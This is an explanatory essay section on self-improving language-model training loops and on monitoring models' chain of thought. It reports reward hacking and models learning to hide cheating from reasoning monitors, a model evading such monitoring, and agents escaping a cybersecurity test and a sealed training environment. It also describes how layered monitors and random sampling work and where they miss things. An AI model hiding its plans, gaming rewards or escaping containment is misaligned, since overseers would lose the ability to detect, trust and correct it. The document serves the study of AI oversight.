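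A question may not be worth practicing even if the solver's answers to it disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes this objection for models that examine images with software tools. R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain the solver is, but not whether a question requires a tool or would teach the solver to use one. The answers can also disagree because the question is badly worded.

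*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stops training the challenger altogether. The model that writes the tasks stays as it is, and only the solver learns, from labels pooled from its own answers. This fits the finding from Absolute Zero that training the proposer added only 1.4 points. The solver minimizes

average error on its own labels + τ × distance from a reference model

The second term limits how far the model can change in one round, and the constant τ sets how strict the limit is. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play had a similar form, but here the reference model need not reflect human behavior, so the penalty can slow the drift without correcting a wrong label.

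Other work extends the loop to new kinds of task. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a proposer describes a picture and writes a question about it, a second model writes code that draws the picture, and a solver answers the question. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that search for information. It found that earlier methods of doing this needed a lot of computation and often did poorly on open-domain questions (those on any subject), partly because their data lacked variety. Its own search agents matched or exceeded strong ones trained on collected questions and answers, without using such a collection themselves. However, the search engine gave them access to text written by people, which is another form of human input.

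*J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge model that scores answers instead of marking them right or wrong. This allows practice on tasks such as writing, which have no exact verifier. Zhao and colleagues had avoided learned judges because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. A judge can score answers to almost any task, but it is less reliable than Python or Lean, which can check only some of the tasks people want AI to do.

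### Reading the model's reasoning

Language models are in one respect easier to supervise than game-playing agents, because they usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's developers could only guess why their Dota 2 bots placed four wards in one spot, and they had to watch hide-and-seek games to discover box surfing. With a language model, developers can read the reasoning or have another model read it. Zhao and colleagues noticed the "uh-oh moment" this way.

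OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning works surprisingly well for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole. Models that planned to cheat on programming tasks often said so openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". But when OpenAI penalized such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide it. A model can avoid this penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning that it plans to cheat.

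Google later found the same problem in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work in October. The full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any released model.

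During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who tracked only the words would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

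*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as saying that the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Penalties may lead a model to leave things out of its reasoning even when they don't apply to the reasoning itself. In small experiments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalized models only for what they wrote in their final answers. When the penalty was for admitting to a certain form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

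Google now avoids training its models against its monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to passages from its report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company considers monitoring models' reasoning one of its most effective techniques, but it found that Argon can often evade this monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

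A model's ability to disguise its reasoning depends partly on how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a study that tested this control with instructions such as "solve a genetics problem without using the word 'chromosome'". GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model from early 2026, followed such instructions in only 0.3% of long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. That is encouraging for loops like Absolute Zero's, since training on right answers alone apparently does not teach a model to disguise its reasoning. But control varies widely between models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more of it, which nobody knew when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

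According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company expanded its monitoring after a July 2026 incident in which agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors for misaligned behavior had not been active during that test.

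Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which probes first check the model's internal state for suspicious patterns. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can review its whole history before the system alerts a person. In September, a model in training gained internet access from an environment that should have been sealed off. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

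According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks the number of warnings from one training step to the next. For its Dota 2 bots, it produced a new skill rating every two hours. Warnings reveal more than skill ratings about how a model achieves its results, but they depend on monitors that recognize the problem.

Because the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, the system also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity they classify as harmless. If a new kind of misbehavior occurs in 45 separate cases and the probes miss them all, there is a 90% chance that at least one reaches the second model. That model still has to recognize the misbehavior, and it has less evidence if the agent has learned in training to leave its plans out of its reasoning.
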